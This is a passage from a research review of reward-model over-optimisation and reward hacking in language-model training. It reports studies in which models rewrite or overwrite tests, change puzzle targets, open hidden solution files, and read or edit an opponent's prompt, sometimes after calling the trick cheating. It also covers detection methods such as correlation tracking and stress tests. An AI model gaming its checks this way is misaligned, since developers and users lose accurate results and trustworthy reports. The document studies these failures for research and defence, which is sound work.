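Human annotators often disagree, while the gold model in the original experiment always picked the answer it scored higher. Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. With perfect labels, they found it hard to see over-optimisation under best-of-n, even at n = 12,500. Annotators in earlier studies had agreed only 60% to 75% of the time, so the team then flipped 25% of the labels at random, and the fall in gold score became visible. Experiments with perfect labels may therefore make over-optimisation look milder than it would be with human feedback.

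Coste and colleagues wanted to know whether several proxies are harder to exploit than one. They trained five on the same data with different random seeds and combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Here is how the three would treat two made-up answers, with half the variance subtracted in the last column:

| Answer | Five proxy scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
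|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 7 | 2.2 | 1 | −0.7 |

One proxy's mistake is enough to make the average prefer B. The other two rules prefer A.

The experiments showed the same difference. With noisy labels and best-of-n, the average still over-optimised, while the two cautious rules did not. All three reached gold scores up to about 75% higher than those of single proxies with 44 million parameters. The ensembles' answers had the higher gold score on only about 58% of prompts, so the improvement is smaller than the 75% figure suggests. Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed it. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

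Running five reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead puts three output layers on one shared network. With a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, the shared network performed about as well as three separate proxies.

An ensemble does not reveal errors that all its members share, and neither do the two reward models that Anthropic fitted to halves of its data. Proxies with the same training data and the same pretrained network will often make the same mistakes.

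### Repeated rounds of feedback

Iterated RLHF retrains the proxy on fresh comparisons between rounds of training, much as engineers re-evaluate a surrogate's solutions. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the final gold score is

R = d × (α − β ln d + β ln k).

In the reinforcement learning example above, splitting the distance of 10.3 into four rounds would raise the score from 1.55 to 3.69. The estimate assumes that distances add up across rounds, and it must fail for very short rounds.

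Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with the same gold model as Coste and colleagues, proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a policy of 410 million. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero, the starting policy's score, once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained.

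Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Using only the latest comparisons, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, worked less well. Averaging the proxies from different rounds was no better than using the newest one, although with larger proxies, ensembles did almost as well as training on all the comparisons.

Starting each round from the original policy worked best. Runs that continued from the previous round's policy often failed to recover once that policy had over-optimised. This is a problem for the formula, which describes that kind of continuation, but it does not test the formula directly, because Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in every round instead of dividing a fixed distance between rounds.

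They also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because averages can hide differences among the highest-scoring answers. They rescaled both sets of scores to mean 0 and variance 1 and calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Holly and colleagues used for sets of solutions. The discrepancy first shrank during training, then grew at high KL divergence, fastest in the first round.

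However, a low MMD is weak evidence that two reward models agree. If the gold model scores three answers −1, 0 and 1, and the proxy scores them 1, 0 and −1, the two score distributions are identical. The MMD is therefore 0, even though the proxy ranks the answers in reverse. Correlating the two models' scores on the same answers would reveal the reversal.

### Direct alignment algorithms

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods use no separate reward model. They treat a multiple of ln(new probability/starting probability) as each answer's reward, and adjust the policy until preferred answers have higher rewards than rejected ones. The answers can still get worse with more optimisation, even though there is no proxy to exploit in the usual sense.

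Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three direct alignment algorithms, DPO, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts, using policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4, rather than a gold reward model, judged how often the policy's summaries beat those in the dataset. This win rate usually rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the limit on divergence was loose, the policy often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest policy over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest barely did when trained with IPO.

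The reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but the best-of-n curve, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well. The result therefore confirms that the win rates rise and then fall, but does not show which formula describes this pattern.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose there are three possible answers, the starting policy gives the first two equal probability, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the reverse. DPO's loss is lowest when the first two answers have equal probability. A policy that gives each of them 50% satisfies this, but so does one that puts nearly all its probability on the third, unjudged answer and splits the rest equally. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so training can move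 probability onto unjudged ones without increasing the loss.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and training data. That would make held-out loss a convenient predictor of robustness, but they found only weak evidence for the hypothesis.

Later results are mostly discouraging. Of Coste and colleagues' five proxies, the one with the highest held-out loss was not over-optimised, while others with lower losses were. Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between accuracy and win rate among policies of the same size.

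*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. Its proxy reward models compare two short stories and output which is better. Some give only the verdict, and others write out their reasoning first. A gold model with 32 billion parameters labelled the training data, and policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters were trained on the proxies' verdicts on new stories the policies wrote. The reasoning proxies agreed with the gold model more often on human-written stories at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the verdict-only proxy reached a higher peak gold rating.

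One reasoning proxy agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the policy trained with the earlier version was better. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two kinds of proxy were also trained by different methods.

The same experiments complicate the finding about policy size. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning proxy, a policy of the same size peaked around training step 320 and one twice as large around step 130. With verdict-only proxies, larger policies did better. Gao and colleagues compared peaks by KL divergence instead of training steps, so the results may not conflict.

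### Errors in the gold model

A gold model is itself a reward model with limited training data. One of Gao and colleagues' examples makes this plain. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a proxy with 12 million parameters chose among n answers:

| n | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
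| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer is "a sponge", but the gold model scores "a pothole" higher. By gold score, the answer from 30,000 samples is better than the answer from 10, but a human reader would disagree. Scores for single questions are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions. Averaging removes random errors of this kind but leaves any systematic errors in the gold model.

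The gold model's systematic errors are especially hard to detect because the proxy learns them from the gold labels. Suppose the gold score is true quality plus an independent error, and the proxy score adds another independent error. If all three parts are normally distributed with equal variance, each point gained on the proxy raises the gold score by two thirds of a point on average but true quality by only one third, so half of the measured improvement is error. For example, if both models score longer answers higher, padding raises both scores and looks like progress.

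Gao and colleagues listed such correlation between reward models as a reason why their results might not transfer to real feedback. The risk is greater in Raychev and colleagues' study, because the gold model, the proxies and the policies all belong to the Qwen3 family. The gold model also gives only verdicts, like the proxies that did best. Raychev and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that fine-tuned judges may revert to the preferences of their base models on unfamiliar text, which would favour proxies that resemble the gold model.

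They did ask a different judge, a larger Qwen3 model, to compare stories from the best policies of each kind on 40 prompts per setting. The table shows how often the policy trained with a verdict-only proxy won. The middle column converts the gap in peak gold ratings into a win rate, assuming the usual Elo scale from chess:

| Proxy size | Expected from gold ratings | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
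| 4 billion | 69% | 43% (17 of 40) |
| 14 billion | 82% | 63% (25 of 40) |

The verdict-only side won 42 of 80 comparisons overall, close to even. The sample is small, and the researchers picked each policy at its highest gold rating, which tends to exaggerate gaps between ratings. Still, the second judge gives little support to the ranking. In the setting with 4-billion-parameter proxies and policies, 94% of the verdict-only policy's stories opened with the same line. The gold model compared stories in pairs, so it could not penalise that repetition across the whole set.

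The gold model also has no known optimum, so Gao and colleagues' curves show how far a policy has fallen from its own peak but not how far that peak is below the best possible score. Letting the gold model choose the best of the same n answers gives a partial reference, the highest gold score in the sample, but better answers may exist that the policy almost never writes.

Scoring answers with a large reward model costs less than using human judges but still takes a lot of computing time. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. An ordinary computer would need seconds or minutes to evaluate a WFG problem 12.5 million times, the same number of evaluations.

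### The case for a learned gold model

A gold model can serve as the true objective inside an experiment despite these errors. If the researcher defines the true objective as the gold score, the measured rise and fall are real, and the pothole is the better answer by definition. The errors matter when someone uses the results to predict what human judges would think.

As a stand-in for human judgement, a gold model has advantages that a formula lacks. The policy writes ordinary text, and the proxy's errors come from training on limited data, as they do in practice. Researchers don't have to choose in advance whether the error will be a narrow exploit, a heavy tail or a missing objective. The gold model learned from human choices, so its scores depend on many features of an answer, such as accuracy, tone and length. Kim and colleagues' complaint that synthetic functions lack the rich patterns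 of text does not apply to it.

Using a gold model much larger than the proxy is meant to reproduce another feature of real feedback, which is that human preferences are too complex for the proxy to capture fully. Gao and colleagues' smallest proxy was 2,000 times smaller than the gold model, but their largest was half its size. Whatever the difference in size, a proxy built on a network similar to the gold model's may also imitate it more easily than it would imitate human judgement, and the experiment would then understate over-optimisation.

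The hump has appeared with several gold models and families of language model, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one scoring network. It is less certain that gold models match human judgement under high optimisation pressure. Raychev and colleagues' gold model agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but people had written all of those stories. Nobody measured its agreement with readers on the stories that the policies wrote after training, which determine where the turning point appears.

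## Language-model tasks whose true reward can be computed exactly

People might not agree with a gold reward model's scores, but that uncertainty disappears if a short program can check the answer. In the testbeds below, a language model writes ordinary text or code and usually trains on a flawed check, while the researchers run a correct check that the model never sees. The correct check is essential because what developers observe during such training is in general not enough to detect the wrong answers that a flawed check accepts (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026, *Verifier Errors in RLVR*).

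### Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) starts from an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine a few given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. With 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, one solution is 83 − 10 − 96/6.

The model receives two Python files and returns edited versions of both. One has the numbers, the target and a blank for the solution, and the other has the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test accepts the returned solution, and 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 only if the solution reaches the original target with the original numbers. The model can get the proxy reward by rewriting the test to accept anything, or by changing the puzzle. In the example above, one trained model changed the target to 175, which is 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. Khalifa and colleagues count an answer as a hack if its proxy reward is 1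 and its true reward is 0.

They trained eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. With reinforcement learning alone, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, while the other six got better at the puzzles.

The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o4-mini had written about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test, as developers commonly do. About 1.2% of those had passed because o4-mini cheated without being asked to. The models still almost never hacked after this fine-tuning, but after reinforcement learning Qwen2.5-7B hacked in 96.3% of cases when it always chose the most likely next token, and in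 85.0% with random sampling. Qwen3-8B also hacked heavily, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20% and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

The cheating examples caused the hacking in Qwen2.5-7B. When Khalifa and colleagues removed them and repeated the training, hacking stayed near zero and the true reward rose to about 0.78.

They also varied the share of cheating examples in a smaller set of 2,000. At 5%, Qwen2.5-3B ended up hacking in about 19% of cases and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B in about 40%. At 10% and 20%, both reached 45% to 52%. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% at every share. The 5% set contained only 100 cheating examples, about half as many as before, yet Llama-3.2-3B hacked far more often. The share of cheating examples therefore seems to matter more than their number, although the smaller set may also have left the model worse at honest solutions.

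Hacking did not always involve over-optimisation in the strict sense. As hacking spread, the true reward fell for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B but levelled off for the two models that learned to hack without examples.

The trained models also produced more hacks on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. The share of hacks among solutions that passed the visible tests rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Another language model identified these hacks, so the figures are less certain than those for the puzzles.

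Researchers disagree about how realistic the setting is. Khalifa and colleagues cite reports of models tampering with tests in commercial training. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) also lets a model rewrite its tests, but does not claim that production systems typically allow this. It notes that restricting the model's permissions would usually be simpler than the paper's remedy.

### Planted exploits in text games

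Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, add exploits to existing games. They start from TextArena, an open collection of text games such as Wordle and Sudoku, and put a program called a wrapper between the model and the game. The wrapper passes on the model's moves and gives it a simulated file system to browse. Their testbed, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, contains four kinds of exploit:

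- **Hidden solution:** a file contains the answer to the game.
- **Bug:** the game's source code has a flaw. In Wordle, for example, the game fills up a guess that is too short with letters from the secret word.
- **Reading a prompt:** in two-player games, a file contains the opponent's private instructions.
- **Editing a prompt:** whatever the model writes in a certain file appears in the opponent's next message.

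The researchers planted every exploit themselves, so the wrapper can detect its use automatically. They tested 12 models on 21 games, with five runs per game. Each run consists of three games in a row, with the model's memory carried over from one game to the next. The hack rate is the share of runs with at least one hack, and the hack-free win rate is the share of hack-free games that the model won.

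| Model | Hidden solution | Bug | Reading a prompt | Editing a prompt | Average hack rate | Hack-free win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 3% | 3% | 8.5% | 52% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.0% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 11% | 44% | 0% | 0% | 13.8% | 48% |
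| o3 | 29% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 16.0% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 40% | 31% | 3% | 19.0% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 8% | 34% | 31% | 20.2% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 12% | 50% | 29% | 0% | 22.7% | 52% |
| GPT-5 Codex | 24% | 40% | 27% | 3% | 23.3% | 53% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 6% | 25.9% | 57% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56% | 32% | 26% | 0% | 28.5% | 51% |

A model's rate of using one exploit is a poor predictor of its rate of using another. Gemini 3.1 Pro used bugs least often but edited the opponent's prompt far more than any other model. Small differences in bug use mean little, because only five games had bugs and a single run changes a model's rate by 4 percentage points.

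The hack-free win rate also needs caution because it can overstate a model's skill. In further tests of five models, most hacked more often as the games got harder, for instance when they had two guesses in Wordle instead of six. If a model hacks mainly in hard games, its hack-free win rate is based mostly on easy ones.

Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced but did not eliminate them. Hiding the solution file had a larger effect on some models. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 always opened it when the prompt gave its location, and never did when they had to find it themselves.

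A flagged action does not prove that a model intended to cheat. The prompts for the main results do not forbid reading other files, and Roth and colleagues accept that a model may open one out of curiosity. But they quote reasoning in which models call a trick cheating and then use it. The testbed measures finished models and does not train them, so it cannot show a turning point.

### Overwriting tests on LeetCode problems

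Another environment trains a model on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. The prompt names a function, run_tests(), that will evaluate the solution, but does not show its code. If the model defines its own run_tests(), that version replaces the real one. Although the prompt contains no description of this loophole, Qwen3-4B learned to exploit it within about 80 to 100 training steps, and by the end of training it did so on about 79% of test problems.

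EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had much less success producing such behaviour. *Investigating reward hacking* describes its library of about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Each exploit has its own flawed checker, and a secure checker provides the true reward. The problem descriptions contain hints about the exploits. The researchers trained Qwen3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using many variations of reinforcement learning. Hacking grew very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked the models to look for hacks. In one example run, the gap between the flawed and secure checkers' rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Much of that gap came from genuine attempts to solve the problems that contained bugs the flawed checkers' tests were not thorough enough to catch.

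### The part played by exploration

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a hack only if the model sometimes produces it. Before training, Qwen3-4B tried to overwrite the LeetCode tests in 0.09% of its answers, or about once every four training steps at 256 answers per step. The same trick works on every LeetCode problem, whereas EleutherAI's models faced many different exploits, so one discovered on one problem would often have been useless on the next. This probably explains part of the difference.

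EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models are also slow to generalise a tendency to hack. After fine-tuning on 13 kinds of exploit, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of 13 new kinds when asked to look for them. When not asked, GPT-OSS used about 25%, while Qwen3 used less than 5%.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) gives a formula for the role of exploration. An exploit's exposure is the number of answers per training step, multiplied by the share that use the exploit and by the share of those that the proxy accepts. For example, if 1% of 256 answers use an exploit and the proxy accepts three quarters of those, the exposure is 1.92.

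Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A program computed the true reward, and a language model acting as a judge supplied the proxy reward. Some such judges accept an answer consisting only of "{" or "Thought process:". The untrained model wrote such answers only 19 times in 174,760 attempts, an exposure below 0.03. Three control runs that started from this low level showed no hacking in 300 steps.

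The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 14 exploits at different frequencies. Hacking took off in 12 of the 33 main runs with this fine-tuning. The first exploit to take off had the highest exposure in all 12, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only six. No exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took off in these runs. Under different training settings, however, the LeetCode hack spread from an initial exposure of at most 0.23.

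Exposure also does not fully determine when hacking begins. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on LeetCode problems and found that a model with a higher initial hacking rate could take longer to reach the point of hacking in half of its answers. Models reached that point sooner when more answers were drawn per prompt, as the formula suggests. The order of the problems also affected the timing. Their label for hacking includes some programs that solve the problem but also define a tampered test, so this point is not necessarily the turning point of the true reward.

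The difficulty of the problems affects how strongly GRPO reinforces a hack. In Lyu and colleagues' setup, with eight answers per group, a rewarded answer gets a weight of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

where q is the share of answers that the judge accepts. The weight is 1.9 if q is 20%, and 0.7 if q is 64%. A successful hack therefore stands out more when honest successes are rare, and all the hacking in their experiments took place on hard problems. This cannot be the whole explanation for the link with difficulty, because Roth and colleagues found a similar pattern without any training.

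### Differences from generated landscapes

The designer of a generated landscape chooses how common an exploit is and how high it scores. In these language-model tasks, the exploit is usually a single act that either works or fails, such as replacing a function. A single answer therefore cannot be slightly over-optimised, so researchers measure how often the model hacks. The nearest equivalent to an exploit's width is how often the starting policy produces it, which corresponds to p in the narrow-exploit example. Khalifa and Lyu and their colleagues changed this frequency by fine-tuning, but this can also change the rest of the model's behaviour.

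The proxy is usually a program whose error comes from a writable file or a missing check, so these experiments cannot show how more preference data or a larger reward model would affect over-optimisation. Lyu and colleagues used learned models as judges, but they did not modify them or control their errors.

Researchers also can't vary the error smoothly in most of these testbeds, since a file is either writable or not. Simpler tasks with an exact answer do allow it. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varies how often a checker wrongly accepts or rejects a program, from 5% to 50%. The best true score during training was 0.892 with both error rates at 5%, 0.869 at 30% and 0.781 at 50%. With both at 50%, the checker's verdict is random, so 0.781 is probably close to what the model could score without learning from the checker.

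*Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that random errors do little harm because a model cannot learn to trigger an error that is unrelated to what it writes. Errors that depend on a keyword or a format are different, because a model can learn to trigger them. Independent noise in a generated problem is harmless for much the same reason as random errors.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. When the checker also accepted answers close to the correct one, the true reward rose and then levelled off too low. By about step 50 the checker was accepting nearly everything, which left GRPO no differences in reward to learn from.

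In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it to mostly correct calculations, and the true reward again levelled off. When it was "python", they wrote imitation code followed by an invented result, and the true reward fell almost to zero. The damage therefore depended on how the models answered when they used the word. A higher error rate did not always do more damage. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer could make the true reward collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides, and so made more errors, led only to a plateau.

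For open-ended writing, researchers can control the error but cannot compute the true reward exactly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) adds an adjustable bonus to a language model's score whenever an answer has a feature such as self-praise. Hacking appeared in six of eight settings. The researchers suspect that the features in the other two were too rare for the model to discover. They use the score without the bonus as their reference for true quality, but that score may have its own biases.

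### A running correlation between proxy and true reward

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, using a proxy reward that the model can exploit gradually. The proxy is a weighted sum of the standardised number of citations, number of legal terms and answer length, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. It ignores whether the answer is correct. The true reward is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 if the model gives no answer.

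Sahoo and Shenk calculated the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over a moving window of 128 values, which they call the Goodhart Divergence Metric. It stayed around zero during training and ended at −0.020. They interpret this as the proxy diverging from the true reward. However, the proxy never measured correctness, so a low correlation was likely from the start. A correlation near zero also doesn't show whether the true reward is rising or falling.

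The metric would be more useful for a proxy that starts out accurate. For the narrow exploit, the correlation starts at 0.98. If the other solutions keep their original distribution, it reaches zero when exploits make up a ninth of all solutions. It is undefined once every solution is an exploit, because both rewards are then constant.

Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, but responses were limited to 256 tokens and the proxy rewarded length up to about 308 words. The model filled the available space, so the limit may have cut off many answers. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this from a learned tendency not to answer, and that a test with a higher limit would do so. They used one model and one random seed.

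They compare their results with the curves of Gao and colleagues, but their early measurements show no initial rise. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45.

The chosen true reward also greatly understates how much worse the model became. Before training, the model answered 50% of the test questions correctly and 40% wrongly, for an average true reward of 0.10. Afterwards it answered 7.2% correctly and 3.7% wrongly, for an average of about 0.03. The true reward fell by only 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, although the model had stopped answering most of the questions.

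## How far results carry over to realistic reward models

Developers want to know what happens when they optimise against a reward model trained on human choices. None of the seven kinds of testbed fully reproduces that situation, and they depart from it in different ways.

| Testbed | Optimum known? | Can the experimenter set the proxy's error? | Is the proxy learned? | Is the optimiser a language model? | Possible Goodhart variants |
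|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated objective with added error | Yes | Yes, exactly | No | No | Regressional, extremal |
| Proxy that omits objectives | Yes | Only by choosing what to omit | No | No | Extremal |
| Surrogate fitted to a test problem | Usually | Indirectly, through the data | Yes | No | Regressional, extremal |
| Ehrlich function | Yes | Indirectly, through the data | In some studies | In some studies | Regressional, extremal |
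| Random decision process | Yes | Yes, as an angle | No | No | Regressional, extremal |
| Gold reward model | No | Indirectly, through data and proxy size | Yes | Yes | Regressional, extremal, causal |
| Text or code task with an exact check | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes | Extremal, causal, perhaps adversarial |

The testbeds that allow exact control over the error do not use a learned proxy or a language model optimiser. Experiments with a gold reward model use both, but their optimum is unknown. An Ehrlich function with a reward model fitted to simulated comparisons would come closest to combining these properties.

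When the test problem is a formula over vectors, an optimiser cannot bypass the goal unless the designer adds a way to do so, and NSGA-II has no goals of its own. Evidence about causal and adversarial Goodhart therefore has to come from experiments with language models.

### The rise and fall of the true objective

The finding most likely to carry over is that the true objective can rise and then fall while the proxy keeps rising. This happens in formulas, in random decision processes and in language-model experiments with a gold reward model. But very different errors produce this pattern, including a narrow exploit, an omitted objective and a larger spread of scores among wrong answers, so seeing it in a generated problem doesn't show which error a real reward model has. The true reward also fell in only a minority of Karwowski and colleagues' data points, and in several experiments with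 exact checks it levelled off instead.

Experiments with human judges would provide the most direct evidence. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) trained Llama 3 models against a fixed judge, either GPT-4 or a Llama model. The four tasks were summarising, following instructions, handling unsafe requests and answering long questions with citations. People also judged outputs from ten training checkpoints. For summaries, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the human scores fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the last.

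The correlation between the judge's scores and human scores can fall without the answers getting worse. Suppose the judge's score is the human score plus an independent error, and the standard deviation of the human scores halves because the trained model's answers grow more alike. A correlation of 0.84 would then drop to 0.61.

Akter and colleagues also plot a decline in the trained model's win rate, which is how often people preferred its outputs, and they call the decline noticeable once the rate is below 50%. Yet they report a win rate of 52.1% for training without countermeasures. Some runs evidently fell below 50%, but the typical run may not have.

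### The place of the turning point

No published study appears to have used a generated problem to predict where a realistic reward model's turning point lies. A value copied from a generated problem would almost certainly be wrong, because the turning point is so sensitive to the details of the error. A small change to one constant in Gao and colleagues' curve, or to one standard deviation in Yano and colleagues' model, moved the turning point by a factor of more than 100.

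Realistic reward models also differ from one another. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models often encode the policies of the organisation that built them, such as which requests to refuse, and are therefore hard to compare or transfer. The turning point depends on the starting policy and the prompts as well. A rule for calculating it from measured properties might carry over. One example is the result that a narrow exploit with probability p produces a turning point near n = 1/√p.

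### The ranking of remedies

There is also no direct evidence on whether a remedy that beats another on a generated problem will do so on a real reward model, but engineers have studied a similar question about optimisers. *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) contains 103 aerodynamic design tasks in eight categories, including wings, whole aircraft and cars. Optimisers were ranked separately in each environment, and the average Spearman correlation between two rankings was 0.013, about what random rankings would give. Bayesian optimisation, which uses a Gaussian process to choose each new point, was among the best methods for delta wings and among the worst for an uncrewed combat aircraft. The rankings also changed with the number of evaluations allowed.

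The near-zero average rules out a single ranking for all tasks, but not a ranking for each type of task. If the tasks fell into two equal groups with opposite rankings, the average would also be close to zero, but knowing a new task's group would be enough to predict its ranking. The much higher correlations between Ehrlich functions and laboratory data don't contradict this result, because they came from 64 versions of one algorithm.

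How well a remedy for over-optimisation works also seems to depend on the type of error. A KL penalty controls over-optimisation when the error is independent and light-tailed, but not when a narrow exploit scores highly. Conservative training of surrogates helped on ZDT4 but not on most of the other synthetic problems. A ranking of remedies is therefore likely to carry over only if the generated proxy and the real one have the same type of error.

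Akter and colleagues tested remedies in both simulated environments and language models, but their results do not show how far findings carry over from one to the other, because the remedies and the measures of success differed. In the simulated environments, countermeasures cut the frequency of reward hacking by 54.6%. For language models, penalising format tricks, switching judges at random and filtering data raised the human win rate by 8.3 percentage points.

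ShapeBench supports one finding from the surrogates fitted to test problems, that predictions tend to be worse at optimised solutions. Its surrogate for wing cross-sections predicts drag with an average error as low as 0.37% under ordinary conditions. But for the design with the best predicted lift-to-drag ratio, the prediction was about 9% off when checked with a more detailed simulation. Fazliani and colleagues attribute the larger error partly to using a ratio, which amplifies small errors, and partly to designs at the edge of the surrogate's reliable range.

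In ShapeBench's car task, every optimiser found visibly unrealistic shapes with very low predicted drag. ShapeBench has no detailed simulation for cars, so their true drag is unknown.

### Methods of detection

Detection is the only one of the four areas where researchers have tested transfer directly. Akter and colleagues compared language models with 15 reinforcement-learning environments. The environments were Atari games, simulated robots, grid worlds and three built to provoke hacking. Experts labelled 2,156 episodes from them, and people labelled 1,200 language-model outputs. The researchers counted a component as transferring if it kept at least 90% of its performance without being modified.

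| Component | Reinforcement learning | Language models | Transferred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking a correlation | Proxy and true reward | Judge and human scores | Yes |
| Perturbations | Physics and state of the environment | Format and content of the text | No, redesigned |
| Checks that a perturbation is valid | Physical limits | Similarity of meaning | No, redesigned |
| Time when hacking appears | Episodes 200 to 800 | Checkpoints 3 to 7 | Similar |
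| Combining detectors | Six detectors | Three detectors | Yes |

Correlation tracking had an AUC of 0.821 in reinforcement learning and 0.798 for language models. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen hacked case higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

The alarm threshold did not carry over to the language-model summaries. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) raised an alarm when the correlation fell by more than 0.5. On the summaries it fell by only 0.23 over the whole run, so that threshold would never have triggered an alarm. The later study used a threshold based on normal variation, and its alarms came after drops of 0.15 and 0.12. Because the AUC does not depend on a threshold, it can look stable even when the threshold needed in practice changes.

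Correlation tracking also needs the true objective, which for language models means human labels. Akter and colleagues write that their system needs no further labels after calibration, but they collected human labels at all ten checkpoints.

#### The Evaluator Stress Test

The perturbation method, called the Evaluator Stress Test, measures whether a score depends on form or substance. For each answer, a program makes five versions with a new format and the same content, and five with new wording and the same format. Let F be the original score minus the average score of the reformatted versions, and C the original score minus the average score of the reworded ones. The test flags an answer if

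G = F / (F + C + a tiny constant)

exceeds 0.6. One of the researchers' examples is a repetitive answer full of bullet points, which the judge rated 8.2 out of 10 and people rated 5.1. Its F was 0.31 and its C was −0.12, so G is 1.63. A good answer with an F of 0.08 and a C of 0.15 has a G of 0.35.

Akter and colleagues state that G always lies between 0 and 1, but it can fall outside that range if C is negative. In their own example, with a C of −0.40, the bullet-point answer would have a G of −3.4 and go undetected. Replacing negative differences with 0 before dividing would fix this.

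They also prove a lower bound on how far the judge's score exceeds the true score. For a flagged answer, this bound is 1.5 × C − 0.15 in the worst case. If an answer's whole score comes from its format, C is close to 0 and the bound is negative, so it gives no guarantee in the clearest cases of hacking.

In reinforcement learning, the corresponding test changes the simulator's physics slightly. If a high reward then disappears, the agent was probably exploiting a bug. The principle is the same, but the designer has to know which features an agent might exploit. The table shows the share of hacked outputs that each method caught:

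| Type of hack | Stress test alone | Correlation alone | All detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
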